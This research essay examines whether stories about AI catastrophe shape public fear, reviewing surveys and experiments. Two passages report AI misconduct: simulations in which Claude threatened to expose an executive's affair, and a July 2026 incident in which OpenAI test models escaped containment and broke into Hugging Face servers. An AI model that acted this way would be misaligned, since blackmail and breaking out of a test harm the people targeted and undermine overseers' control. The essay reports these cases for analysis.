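On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The scenario, written as if in June 2028, describes AI agents replacing so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. It is about economic harm, not people losing control of AI.

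The next day, the S&P 500 fell more than 1% and the Dow Jones 1.7%, according to Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026). Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026) reported that many companies named in the scenario fell much further, with three software firms, including CrowdStrike, each losing over 9%. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) said the scenario had caused the falls. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously called this possibly the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

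The more careful version is easier to defend because investors were also reacting that day to changes in American tariffs and to new features in an AI programming tool from Anthropic. Oninvest attributed IBM's 13% fall to that tool, while Small listed the fall among the effects of the scenario.

Subtracting the market's fall from that of the named firms roughly removes the effect of general news. If a firm lost 9% when the market lost 1%, this leaves 8 percentage points to explain. But those 8 points would also include the effect of any bad news specific to software companies, such as a new product from Anthropic. It would be better to compare the named firms with similar software firms that the scenario did not name.

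Even if the scenario caused some of the selling, the sellers may not have believed it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days. A trader who fully agreed with the rebuttal could still have sold on Monday morning because she expected other people to be frightened.

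## Do stories about dangerous AI make people more worried about it?

There is much less research on whether films and stories about dangerous AI worry the public than on the effects of films about nuclear war or climate change. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that asked people how much science fiction they watch. Most of these surveys predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so their respondents had barely used AI and knew it mainly from films and the news.

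Bo, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, reviewed nine studies from 2011 to 2023 and concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. The best-known surveys and experiments give much less clear results. The reviewers searched for work on the impact of "negative stereotypes", so they were more likely to find papers by researchers who already suspected harm. They also summarised the findings in words instead of pooling effect sizes.

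### What science-fiction viewers think of AI

The strongest of the surveys is *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), a panel study funded by the Charles Koch Foundation. It covered a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Respondents said how often they watched science fiction, from "nearly every day" to less than a few times a month. They also said whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI. Brewer and colleagues combined these three answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly supportive).

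Frequent viewers of science fiction were about as supportive of AI as other people, once Brewer and colleagues had controlled for education, politics, religion and several other characteristics. Viewing didn't predict a change in support over the six months either. Each step up in viewing frequency went with a change of 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.03. There are three steps from the least frequent viewers to the most frequent, so the estimated difference between them is

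3 × 0.02 = 0.06 points,

with a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.24. Even the lower end of that interval is only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

This makes it unlikely that science fiction was turning its regular viewers sharply against AI in 2020. But most of these viewers had probably been watching it for years before the first interview, so Bartels's complaint about election panels applies here too.

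Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 13% mentioned AI getting out of control or doing harm, but only 56 of the 1,936 respondents, or 3%, mentioned machines taking over or the end of the world. Another 11% named science fiction, most often *The Terminator* or its fictional defence system, Skynet. Frequent viewers were more likely than others to mention science fiction, but no more likely to mention harm. People who mentioned a film were about as supportive of AI as people who didn't.

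Nader, Toprac and colleagues came closer to measuring the fear that films might cause in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). In spring 2020 they surveyed 1,222 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, education and gender. From a list of things AI can do, 228 people (19%) picked "take over the world", while 624 picked "replace human jobs". The 560 people who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI can take over the world.

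How realistic people found AI on screen mattered more, though in an odd way. Nader and colleagues report that those who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically were 1.3 times more likely to believe that AI could take over the world, and 2.8 times more likely to be optimistic about its future. These figures are ratios of odds, which make differences look larger than percentages do. Their data give these percentages:

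| | Think screen AI is realistic | Think it is unrealistic |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| Optimistic about AI (of those who took a side) | 83% | 64% |

The five-point gap in belief in a takeover has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Nader and colleagues report a statistically significant relationship, but their test probably also included people who had no opinion about realism. The gap in optimism is much too large to be due to chance.

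The people who found screen AI realistic may have been more optimistic because they were thinking of characters like the lovable robot in *Wall-E*. When Nader and colleagues asked which images of AI came to mind, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. Respondents were also less likely to call the *Terminator* films realistic (35%) than *Her* (54%), in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. In the focus groups that preceded the survey, only one participant found a doomsday scenario like the one in *The Terminator* realistic, and that person imagined an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" that would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

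An older survey found that people who had seen more robot films were less negative about robots. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) reports the results from 287 people, who filled in a standard questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots and said which of 12 films they had seen. The correlation between the number of films seen and negative attitudes was −0.28, so the number of films accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Three films with sympathetic robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, were each linked to more favourable attitudes. None of the films with menacing robots, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had a detectable link in either direction.

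Riek and colleagues had an unusual sample. Almost half of the respondents were at a London event, where they had come in costume after buying tickets to a surprise film that turned out to be *Blade Runner*. They filled in the questionnaire just before entering a room to meet a real robot. The rest answered online, after seeing the survey on Facebook, a university bulletin board or similar places. Bo and colleagues accepted only journal articles, so their review would have excluded this conference paper.

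In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), 113 of 121 respondents said that science fiction had influenced their view of AI at least slightly, though only 16 called the influence extreme. But the researchers had advertised the survey in online forums about science fiction and AI and then among their own contacts, and a third of the respondents had doctorates. People also can't know what they would have thought of AI if they had never seen *The Matrix*. The researchers didn't ask respondents in which direction science fiction had influenced them, and 59% expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives.

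### Why the surveys point in different directions

Hours spent watching science fiction are a poor measure of exposure to stories about catastrophe. Someone who watches it every night may be watching *Star Trek*, in which the android Data is one of the heroes. If friendly machines reassure viewers and hostile ones alarm them, the two effects may largely cancel out in a survey that counts only hours.

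Self-selection probably explains much of the rest. Riek and colleagues suggested this explanation, since people who enjoy science fiction may already be interested in technology. Fans also tend to be keener than other people on technologies that exist only in fiction, such as uploading a mind to a computer, even though films often show these going badly wrong. Their enthusiasm could completely hide any worry the stories cause.

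Suppose that 20% of technology enthusiasts worry about AI, compared with 50% of everyone else. Suppose also that enthusiasts make up 70% of science-fiction fans but only 30% of other people. (All these figures are invented.) If films have no effect, the share of fans who worry is

0.70 × 20 + 0.30 × 50 = 29%,

and the share of other people who worry is

0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 50 = 41%.

Suppose that films raise the fans' figure by 8 points, to 37%. Fans would still be less worried than other people, so a researcher who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that the films had reassured fans.

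This would also explain why Brewer and colleagues found no overall relationship while Riek and colleagues found a favourable one. Brewer and colleagues controlled for people's reliance on technology and their deference to scientists, among other things, which should reduce the enthusiasts' influence on the result. Riek and colleagues did not adjust for these factors.

What people do besides watching may matter as well. In the panel survey, the relationship between science fiction and support for AI depended on whether people followed technology news and whether they talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues. If both habits run from 0 (rarely) to 3 (nearly every day), each step up in science-fiction viewing went with a change in support of

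0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk.

Multiplying by three gives the predicted difference between the most and least frequent viewers:

| Follows technology news | Talks about technology | Difference in support (0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|---:|
| Rarely | Rarely | +0.06 |
| Nearly every day | Rarely | +0.60 |
| Rarely | Nearly every day | −0.75 |
| Nearly every day | Nearly every day | −0.21 |

For a respondent with average habits, the difference is only about +0.04, because the two influences nearly cancel.

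Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was more often positive than negative about AI in 2020, made friendly machines seem plausible and hostile ones exaggerated. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because menacing stories are more fun to talk about. Similarly, Feldman and Sigelman found that press coverage and conversations influenced people more than the film *The Day After* itself did.

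I would not put much weight on the exact numbers. Probably few people talk about technology every day without following any news about it, so the largest negative figure applies to a rare kind of person. These combinations, together with a similar link between news and talk, explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support. But they suggest that the same film could have different effects in 2020 and 2026 if the news around it has become more negative.

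### Reminding people of killer robots

Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection, though one on killer robots reminded people of films instead of showing them one. In a study published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction explains why Americans oppose autonomous weapons. Supporters of these weapons had accused campaigners of scaring the public by calling the weapons "killer robots". Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of the weapons and which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots.

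In the experiment, some respondents read about "killer robots" and others about "autonomous weapons". Half answered questions about films before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that they would have these stories in mind, and half answered them afterwards. Neither the name nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the public as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that the name did not change support for a campaign to ban the weapons, though she thought it did affect media coverage of the campaign.

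People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Being reminded of science fiction increased opposition further, but only among the keenest fans.

These two findings about fans are not equally strong. The link between being a fan and opposing the weapons is a correlation, so fans may oppose them for some other reason. The reminder was assigned at random, but not many fans can have received it. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents were keen fans (an invented figure), about 50 would have received the reminder, and the margin of error on the difference between them and the other 50 would be about 20 percentage points. Only a very large effect could be detected in so small a group, and researchers who look at several subgroups will sometimes find an apparent effect by chance.

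Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans' fear of autonomous weapons comes from the weapons themselves, not from films. They point out that few respondents mentioned science fiction unprompted when explaining their views, and that most gave moral or tactical reasons. But people may not know where their fears come from. Many of Green and Brock's readers forgot whether a story was fact or fiction, and someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill may have absorbed that idea from films years ago. When Santos and colleagues asked directly, almost all their respondents said science fiction had influenced them, but neither direct answers nor unprompted explanations reliably measure that influence.

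The reminder is a good test of the availability heuristic because it made the films easier to recall just before people gave their opinion. It can't show how the films affected people when they first saw them, because both halves of the sample had already lived for decades in a country where most people recognise the Terminator, including many who have never watched it.

The experiment also shows why it matters which attitude a study measures. The film-watchers in Riek and colleagues' study were more favourable to robots, while the fans in Young and Carpenter's study were more hostile to robot weapons. These findings are compatible, because a person can want robots to do housework and still oppose arming them.

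Another experiment, which used pictures and text instead of a reminder, did change opinion. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which most of the same team showed people images of AI with a short text. The images showed either benign helper robots or menacing fictional machines, such as Skynet. The text presented AI either as a tool for social progress or as a danger people might not be able to control. Support for AI was highest among people who got the hopeful text with benign images, and lowest among those who got the alarming text with menacing images. Brewer and colleagues take this as evidence that pictures and arguments reinforce each other when they match. That fits their finding about viewers who follow the news, and it suggests that a frightening film may affect opinion more when the news is also frightening.

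### A full-length film about a friendly robot

Few researchers have randomly assigned people to watch a whole film about an intelligent machine. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. The two groups were equally absorbed in their films. All the students then answered questions about robots that care for elderly people, and did so again online about two weeks later.

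Students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do. Their average was one point higher on a five-point scale, and still 0.97 points higher two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points immediately after the film (95% interval about −0.3 to 0.7) and 0.12 points two weeks later.

Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, which was statistically significant. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with a rise of 0.38 points in how well students felt care robots fitted their own principles. Each extra point on that measure went with a rise of 0.79 points in willingness to use a robot. Multiplying these gives

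1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30 points.

The study randomised only who saw the film, so the second and third links could have other explanations. For example, students who already liked the idea of care robots may have given more thought to what the robots could do. The indirect effect is also about twice as large as the film's overall effect, so something else must have lowered willingness. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a new technology can also put people off it.

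The experiment was too small to settle this. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups needs roughly

16 / *d*² people in each group.

A study with 28 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of at least √(16/28), or about 0.76, standard deviations. The average effect of filmed and broadcast stories in Rahmani and colleagues' data was 0.236, less than a third of that.

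*Robot and Frank* gave students a more detailed picture of a care robot but did not clearly change whether they wanted one. Similarly, *The Day After* changed how people pictured a nuclear war more than it changed their policy views. A film about an AI catastrophe might also make such a catastrophe easier to imagine without changing people's views on what to do about AI. However, Appel and colleagues caution that a film in which technology is the dangerous result of human arrogance might have had more negative effects.

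A futuristic setting could also weaken a film's influence. Appel and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which David Rapp and colleagues put the same information into either a fantastic story or a more ordinary one. Readers later used information from both to answer questions about the real world, but used it less when it came from the fantastic story. Perhaps people can more easily keep a story separate from their knowledge of the world when it is set on a spaceship. If so, a film about an AI company in present-day San Francisco should affect people's beliefs more than *The Matrix* does.

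### Reading articles about catastrophe

The most recent experiment, by Hou and colleagues, used articles on AI risk, not a drama. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They included the "Doomsday" packet of articles to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. The US National Science Foundation and a South Korean ministry funded the work.

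Participants in the Doomsday group read seven or eight pages taken from three sources. The first was a Center for AI Safety paper on how AI could cause a catastrophe. The second was a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google and warned of the technology's dangers. The third was a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The Anthropic report is the closest of the three to a story because it has a character with something to lose.

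On five-point scales, the 97 readers' average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Their agreement that humans might lose control of AI also fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, which is surprising because they had just read about AI seeking power.

The questions explain it. Before reading, people said whether they agreed with mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they got much stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement therefore fell in every group. The other four groups, who had read neutral explanations of language models or of the systems that recommend films and products, answered the same questions, so they provide the comparison that Hou and colleagues did not make for this packet:

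| Average score (five-point scales) | Change in Doomsday group | Average change in other groups | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

Doomsday readers ended up more worried about losing control than the other groups did. That difference has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, calculated from the reported statistics. The result is less certain when the comparison includes only people who had read about language models, because the difference shrinks to about 0.2. The other two differences stay about the same size.

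Part of each difference arises because the neutral articles made their readers slightly more positive about AI. A group that had read nothing about AI would have been a better comparison. The changes are also modest. The differences for society and safety testing are half a point, which Hou and colleagues treated as a small but meaningful effect.

The articles had little effect on other opinions. Readers' views on whether users, developers or the AI itself should bear responsibility for harm moved by less than a tenth of a point on a three-point scale. Hou and colleagues also asked six questions about whether AI will match or replace doctors, teachers, experts and human company. Some answers moved up and others down, leaving the average unchanged. The largest change was a 9-point rise in the share who thought AI would put human experts out of work, which Hou and colleagues consider inconclusive.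 The articles seem to have changed opinions mainly on the subjects they discussed, as *The Day After* did. If they had simply put people in a gloomy mood, readers should have become more pessimistic about jobs as well.

Hou and colleagues didn't ask about the probability of extinction. They also questioned people only once after the reading, so any effects may have faded within a month, as they did in Schneider-Mayerson's climate experiment. Participants earned $16.50 for completing the task, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test, so the remaining participants had read more carefully than most people read an article on AI risk at home.

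### An audience that now uses AI

Hou and colleagues' participants had far more experience of AI than the people in the older surveys. They had no background in computer science, but 89% had used a chatbot. In Nader and colleagues' sample from 2020, just over a third used a digital assistant at least weekly, and assistants then could do little more than set a timer or play a song.

If Bartels is right that experience makes opinions firmer, people who use AI for tasks such as planning a holiday would be hard to persuade with a film that shows it as useless or always malicious. But people learn very little from using a chatbot about whether a much more capable system could escape human control. Their opinions on that could still be uncertain and easy to change, even if they have firm opinions about AI as a product.

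In Kestin and Soares's survey, people who had read little about AI risk changed their estimates much more than the self-described experts did. The size of the change seems to depend on how much people have read about the danger, which may have little to do with how often they use AI. But the survey covered a single audience listening to an argument, so it is weak evidence about films.

Experience with AI could also make stories about it more persuasive. In 2004, some Norwich cinemagoers resisted *The Day After Tomorrow* because they couldn't believe a whole city would freeze in a day. People who have watched an AI write a computer program may find a film about a dangerous AI easier to believe than people did in 2020. The older surveys can't show which of these influences is stronger.

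### Testing *The AI Doc* and *AI 2027*

None of these experiments showed people a full film about an AI catastrophe and then asked them about extinction. The effect of such a film on worry about extinction therefore remains a guess, based on experiments that used friendly robots, reminders and newspaper articles.

The most prominent recent film on the subject, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), is a documentary, so it isn't strictly a dramatised depiction. Its director, Daniel Roher, interviews the heads of AI companies, researchers and critics. He began work on it when he was about to become a father. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview from October, Roher said that he was "really scared" and was struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life. This describes the film's effect on its director, who had spent far longer with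 the subject than any viewer will.

Tristan Harris, a campaigner who appears in *The AI Doc*, told Democracy Now! that companies and countries will stop racing when "the fear of all of us losing becomes bigger" than their fear of losing to each other. His claim is as much about the people in charge of AI as about the public. It also requires more than fear, since both sides in the argument over *The Day After* already feared nuclear war.

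The interview contains no measurements of how *The AI Doc* affected audiences. A before-and-after poll would now be hard to interpret because, as Democracy Now! reports, a series of hacks and other incidents involving AI has caused further alarm since the film came out. Three Mile Island created the same problem for anyone studying *The China Syndrome*. The AI incidents may also have led people to see *The AI Doc*.

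A randomised experiment could still separate the film's effect from that of the news. Researchers could show one group the film, a second group an equally absorbing film on a different subject, and a third group a plain article containing the same claims about AI. All three groups would see the same headlines in the following weeks. The researchers would ask separately how likely people think extinction is, how often they worry about it and what they want governments to do, both on the day and a month later.

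To detect the average effect of 0.236 standard deviations, such a study would need about 16 / 0.236² ≈ 290 people in each group, whereas the Doomsday group had 97. If the true effect were closer to the 0.11 that Rahmani and colleagues found in field experiments, each group would need about 1,300.

*AI 2027* would be cheaper to test because it is a text. Researchers could give everyone the same story up to the point where its two endings split, then randomly assign each reader either the ending in which AI wipes out humanity or the other one. Any difference between the groups would have to come from the ending. If readers of the other ending were as worried about AI but more confident that people could do something about it, that would support Witte's theory that fear leads to action when people can see a response that works.

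## Do catastrophe stories mislead people about AI or distract them from present harms?

Critics say that stories about AI catastrophe give people a false picture of the danger and draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. A film could make its audience worry about the wrong things without making them more worried about AI overall.

### Robots, hatred and a rescue

In a typical film about dangerous AI, the machines have bodies, hate people and lose at the last minute. Researchers who warn of catastrophe usually describe different dangers. A system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might delete patients' names without malice, and a far more capable system with the wrong goal could do far more damage. A person might also use an obedient system to design a weapon.

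*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique of *AI 2027* and a similar book, breaks the usual argument for extinction into three steps: AI begins to improve itself, becomes much more intelligent than people, and has goals that conflict fatally with theirs. None of these steps requires robots or an AI that hates people.

Popular films favour human-like machines. For *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023), students at SWPS University in Warsaw looked for recurring themes in 51 films and 22 series or episodes, most of them popular or highly rated. They recorded "humanisation", or giving machines a human body or human emotions, 113 times, compared with 58 for the next most common theme.

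In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because they feel familiar. He called this "good-story bias". It is similar to the availability heuristic, applied to fiction. Few films show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, because that would not be entertaining, yet Bostrom thought it might be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots.

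Bostrom suggested that films may lead people to overestimate the chance of a robot war that humans win and underestimate the chance of a quick extinction with no fight. This is almost the opposite of dismissing extinction from AI because it sounds like a film, as people sometimes do. Suppose someone gives the war a 10% chance and the extinction a 1% chance (both figures are invented). If she decides that films have doubled her first estimate and cut her second to a third of what it should be, her corrected figures are 5% and 3%. She now thinks catastrophe is less likely overall, but extinction is three times as likely as she first thought.

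Researchers can tell good stories too. One expert whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories" about superintelligence. The expert thought these stories made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this did not make it the greatest risk.

### What people say they fear

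Some years before ChatGPT, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, tested how the British public reacted to the main stories about AI. Cave and Dihal had earlier sorted English-language stories into four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, people hope that AI will spare them work and fear that it will make them obsolete. They hope that it will give them power over enemies and fear that it will rise up against them. The survey put all eight ideas to a representative sample of 1,078 people, leaving out those who had never heard of AI:

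| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Become better company than people | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
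| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The better-known ideas were mostly the ones people thought likely, as we would expect from good-story bias. But people may also talk more about futures that already seem likely, which would produce the same pattern. The two best-known ideas are not very dramatic, and respondents did not simply believe the most dramatic story. The idea that computers might become more powerful than us was better known than the idea that AI might strengthen the military, but fewer people thought it likely.

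The survey also offers conflicting clues about where these ideas come from. Men were more likely than women to have heard of machines becoming more powerful than people (48% against 39%), which Cave and colleagues suggest is because science fiction has long been aimed at boys. But people with lower incomes and less education were less likely than others to have heard of the idea, even though tabloid newspapers often illustrate news about AI with pictures of the Terminator.

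When the survey asked people to describe AI to a friend, 25% of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Cave and colleagues worry that picturing AI as a robot makes people think of armed machines and overlook biased algorithms.

In May 2023 the polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,008 Poles face to face for the Warsaw students' report, and 62% said AI reminded them of robots. According to SWPS University, 48% were concerned that AI could take human form, 47% that it could become independent of humans, and 45% that it could form close relationships with people. The margin of error is about 3 points, so these figures don't show that Poles are more concerned about AI taking human form than about it becoming independent.

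They also don't show that films caused the concern. Someone may dislike the idea of AI in human form because of chatbots and fake videos that pass for real people. The questions may also have encouraged people to think of robots. The students had based the questions partly on interviews with each other and their acquaintances about images they associated with AI, and robots were probably the most common.

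About 300 of the Poles said they learned about AI from science-fiction films and series. Only 24% of them had a negative attitude to AI, compared with 33% of the whole sample. That implies a figure of about 37% for everyone else:

(0.33 × 1,008 − 0.24 × 300) / 708 ≈ 0.37.

Bieńko and colleagues conclude that films help people get used to AI. But better-educated people were more likely to name films as a source, so self-selection could also explain the result.

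In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half before ChatGPT's release and half after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

The 60 students in Vicsek and Pinter's study imagined bad futures with plots, such as a civil war between humans and robots, while their good futures were mostly vague or modest improvements on the present, such as a robot that washes the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap". Fifty of the students mentioned science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Yet most expected only milder versions of the problems in films, and typically placed the extreme versions 100 to 200 years away.

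The interviews make it plausible that films supply the plots, but they included no comparison group of people who grew up without films. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Even without films, disasters may be easier to describe than happy societies, because conflict gives a story its shape. And a student who says "like the Matrix" may be using shorthand for a fear she got elsewhere.

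American polls suggest that many people already fear something close to what researchers fear. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. Unintended harm is closer to the hospital example than to *The Terminator*, although the question did not mention catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, more people feared human misuse of AI than AI agents acting on their own. Even if films have taught people to expect hostile robots, people still have these other worries.

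### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

AI already contributes to biased decisions, misinformation, fake pornography and job losses. Critics argue that public attention is limited, so focusing on imaginary machines leaves less of it for the people these problems affect. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies.

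In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risks distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with opening paragraphs about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read differed in content but not in style.

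The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with seeing nothing. Hoes and Gilardi measured each outcome in the third experiment and in one of the first two:

| Judgement | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
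| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only one figure, the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, supports the idea of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold for statistical significance, three or four of those would pass by chance even if all were false. After a correction for this, the fall narrowly missed significance.

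The fall disappeared when the researchers repeated the question with a larger sample. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 points for the third experiment, which makes a large distraction effect unlikely. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they had seen.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats these results as proof that the distraction claim is false. Its title suggests the stronger claim that one worry about AI tends to increase another. The first experiment supports this, since headlines about extinction also made immediate harms seem more possible, but the evidence was weaker in the third. Hoes was more cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

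Her caution is justified, because the experiments could have missed some kinds of distraction. Distracted people forget about a problem, but a question that names it reminds them. They might say that biased algorithms matter a great deal even if they hadn't thought about the issue for a month. An open-ended question that didn't name any harms would be a better test. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings of the harms, petition signatures and views on policy, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

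Five headlines are also very different from a film. They take a few minutes to read and have no characters or plot to absorb the reader. A successful film holds people's attention for two hours and can stay in the news for weeks. It might therefore distract people from present harms more than headlines do or, if worrying about one risk does make people worry more about others, raise concern about those harms more.

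A survey of individuals also can't show whether institutions become distracted. If a parliamentary committee devotes three of its ten hearings a year to extinction, it has only seven left for everything else, even if every member is as worried about biased algorithms as before. Critics could therefore be right that newspapers and governments are distracted, even if Hoes and Gilardi are right about the public.

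### A picture of an unfamiliar danger

Defenders of these stories reply that people need a concrete picture of a danger nobody has experienced. Anna Mazgal heads Wikimedia Europe, which commissioned the Warsaw students' report. In the report's introduction, she asked whether European lawmakers were discussing bans on some uses of AI by police and courts because of evidence, or because enough of them had seen *RoboCop* to imagine AI without constraints. She offered no evidence that the film had influenced anyone. But a lawmaker could learn from the film to ask who controls a policing machine, even if real police software looks nothing like a cyborg.

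Some of the Budapest students made a similar argument. They considered films exaggerated but useful for drawing attention to ethical risks.

*Robot and Frank* gave its viewers a clearer idea of care robots, but a film's picture can be clear and still wrong, like the sudden ice age in *The Day After Tomorrow*. A story about AI will help people only if it is accurate about what matters, such as how people might lose control of a system.

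Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it resembles a film. A few of their students had reacted against the gloom of such films and become more positive about AI.

### When AI agents left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The press immediately compared this with films. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, report that 22 July became known as "Skynet Day". They also mention the velociraptors that learn to open a door in *Jurassic Park*, and HAL, the computer that decides to kill the astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In August, The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) reported both companies' admissions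 that experimental models had reached the wider web without the companies' knowledge.

Old catastrophe stories correctly anticipated some of what happened with AI. Machines got out of a place their makers thought was secure and did something nobody had told them to do, so people who dismissed such escapes as science fiction were wrong.

The films were a poor guide to the models' motive. OpenAI had told the models to attempt advanced hacking as a test of their abilities, and had turned off some safeguards. According to DW, the models used substantial computing power to look for a way onto the internet. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that they apparently chose Hugging Face because it had information they needed for their task. Nothing in these accounts suggests hostility to people. Skynet, which starts a nuclear war to destroy humanity,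 is therefore a worse comparison than HAL, which kills partly to protect its mission. The velociraptors may be the best comparison, because their keepers underestimated what they could do.

Good-story bias may have affected the coverage too, since a rogue machine escaping makes a better story than a company switching off safeguards and failing to contain its own test. Both descriptions fit the incident, but the second draws more attention to the people responsible. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that OpenAI has long promoted a story about how dangerous its models are, which investors take as a sign of how powerful they are.

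The incidents could make films about AI more persuasive, since an escape no longer seems so far-fetched. The Budapest interviews ended in February 2025, so they can't show whether students would still place such dangers a century or more away. But the incidents could also mislead people who have learned from films to watch for hatred. They might be reassured that the models were only trying to complete a test, even though breaking into another company's computers to complete it is much closer than hatred to what researchers had warned about.

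## Do stories about ruthless rulers and companies make audiences angry?

A film about the escape from OpenAI's test could cast either the models or the managers who turned off the safeguards as the villains. Psychologists would expect the first version to make audiences mainly afraid of AI and the second to make them mainly angry with the company.

This prediction comes from appraisal theory, which holds that people's emotions depend on how they interpret an event. For *Patterns of Cognitive Appraisal in Emotion* (1985), Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked students to recall times when they had felt each of 15 emotions and to describe how the situation had seemed to them. When they were angry, they were usually sure what had happened and held another person responsible, whereas when afraid they were very unsure what would happen next and tended to feel at the mercy of circumstances.

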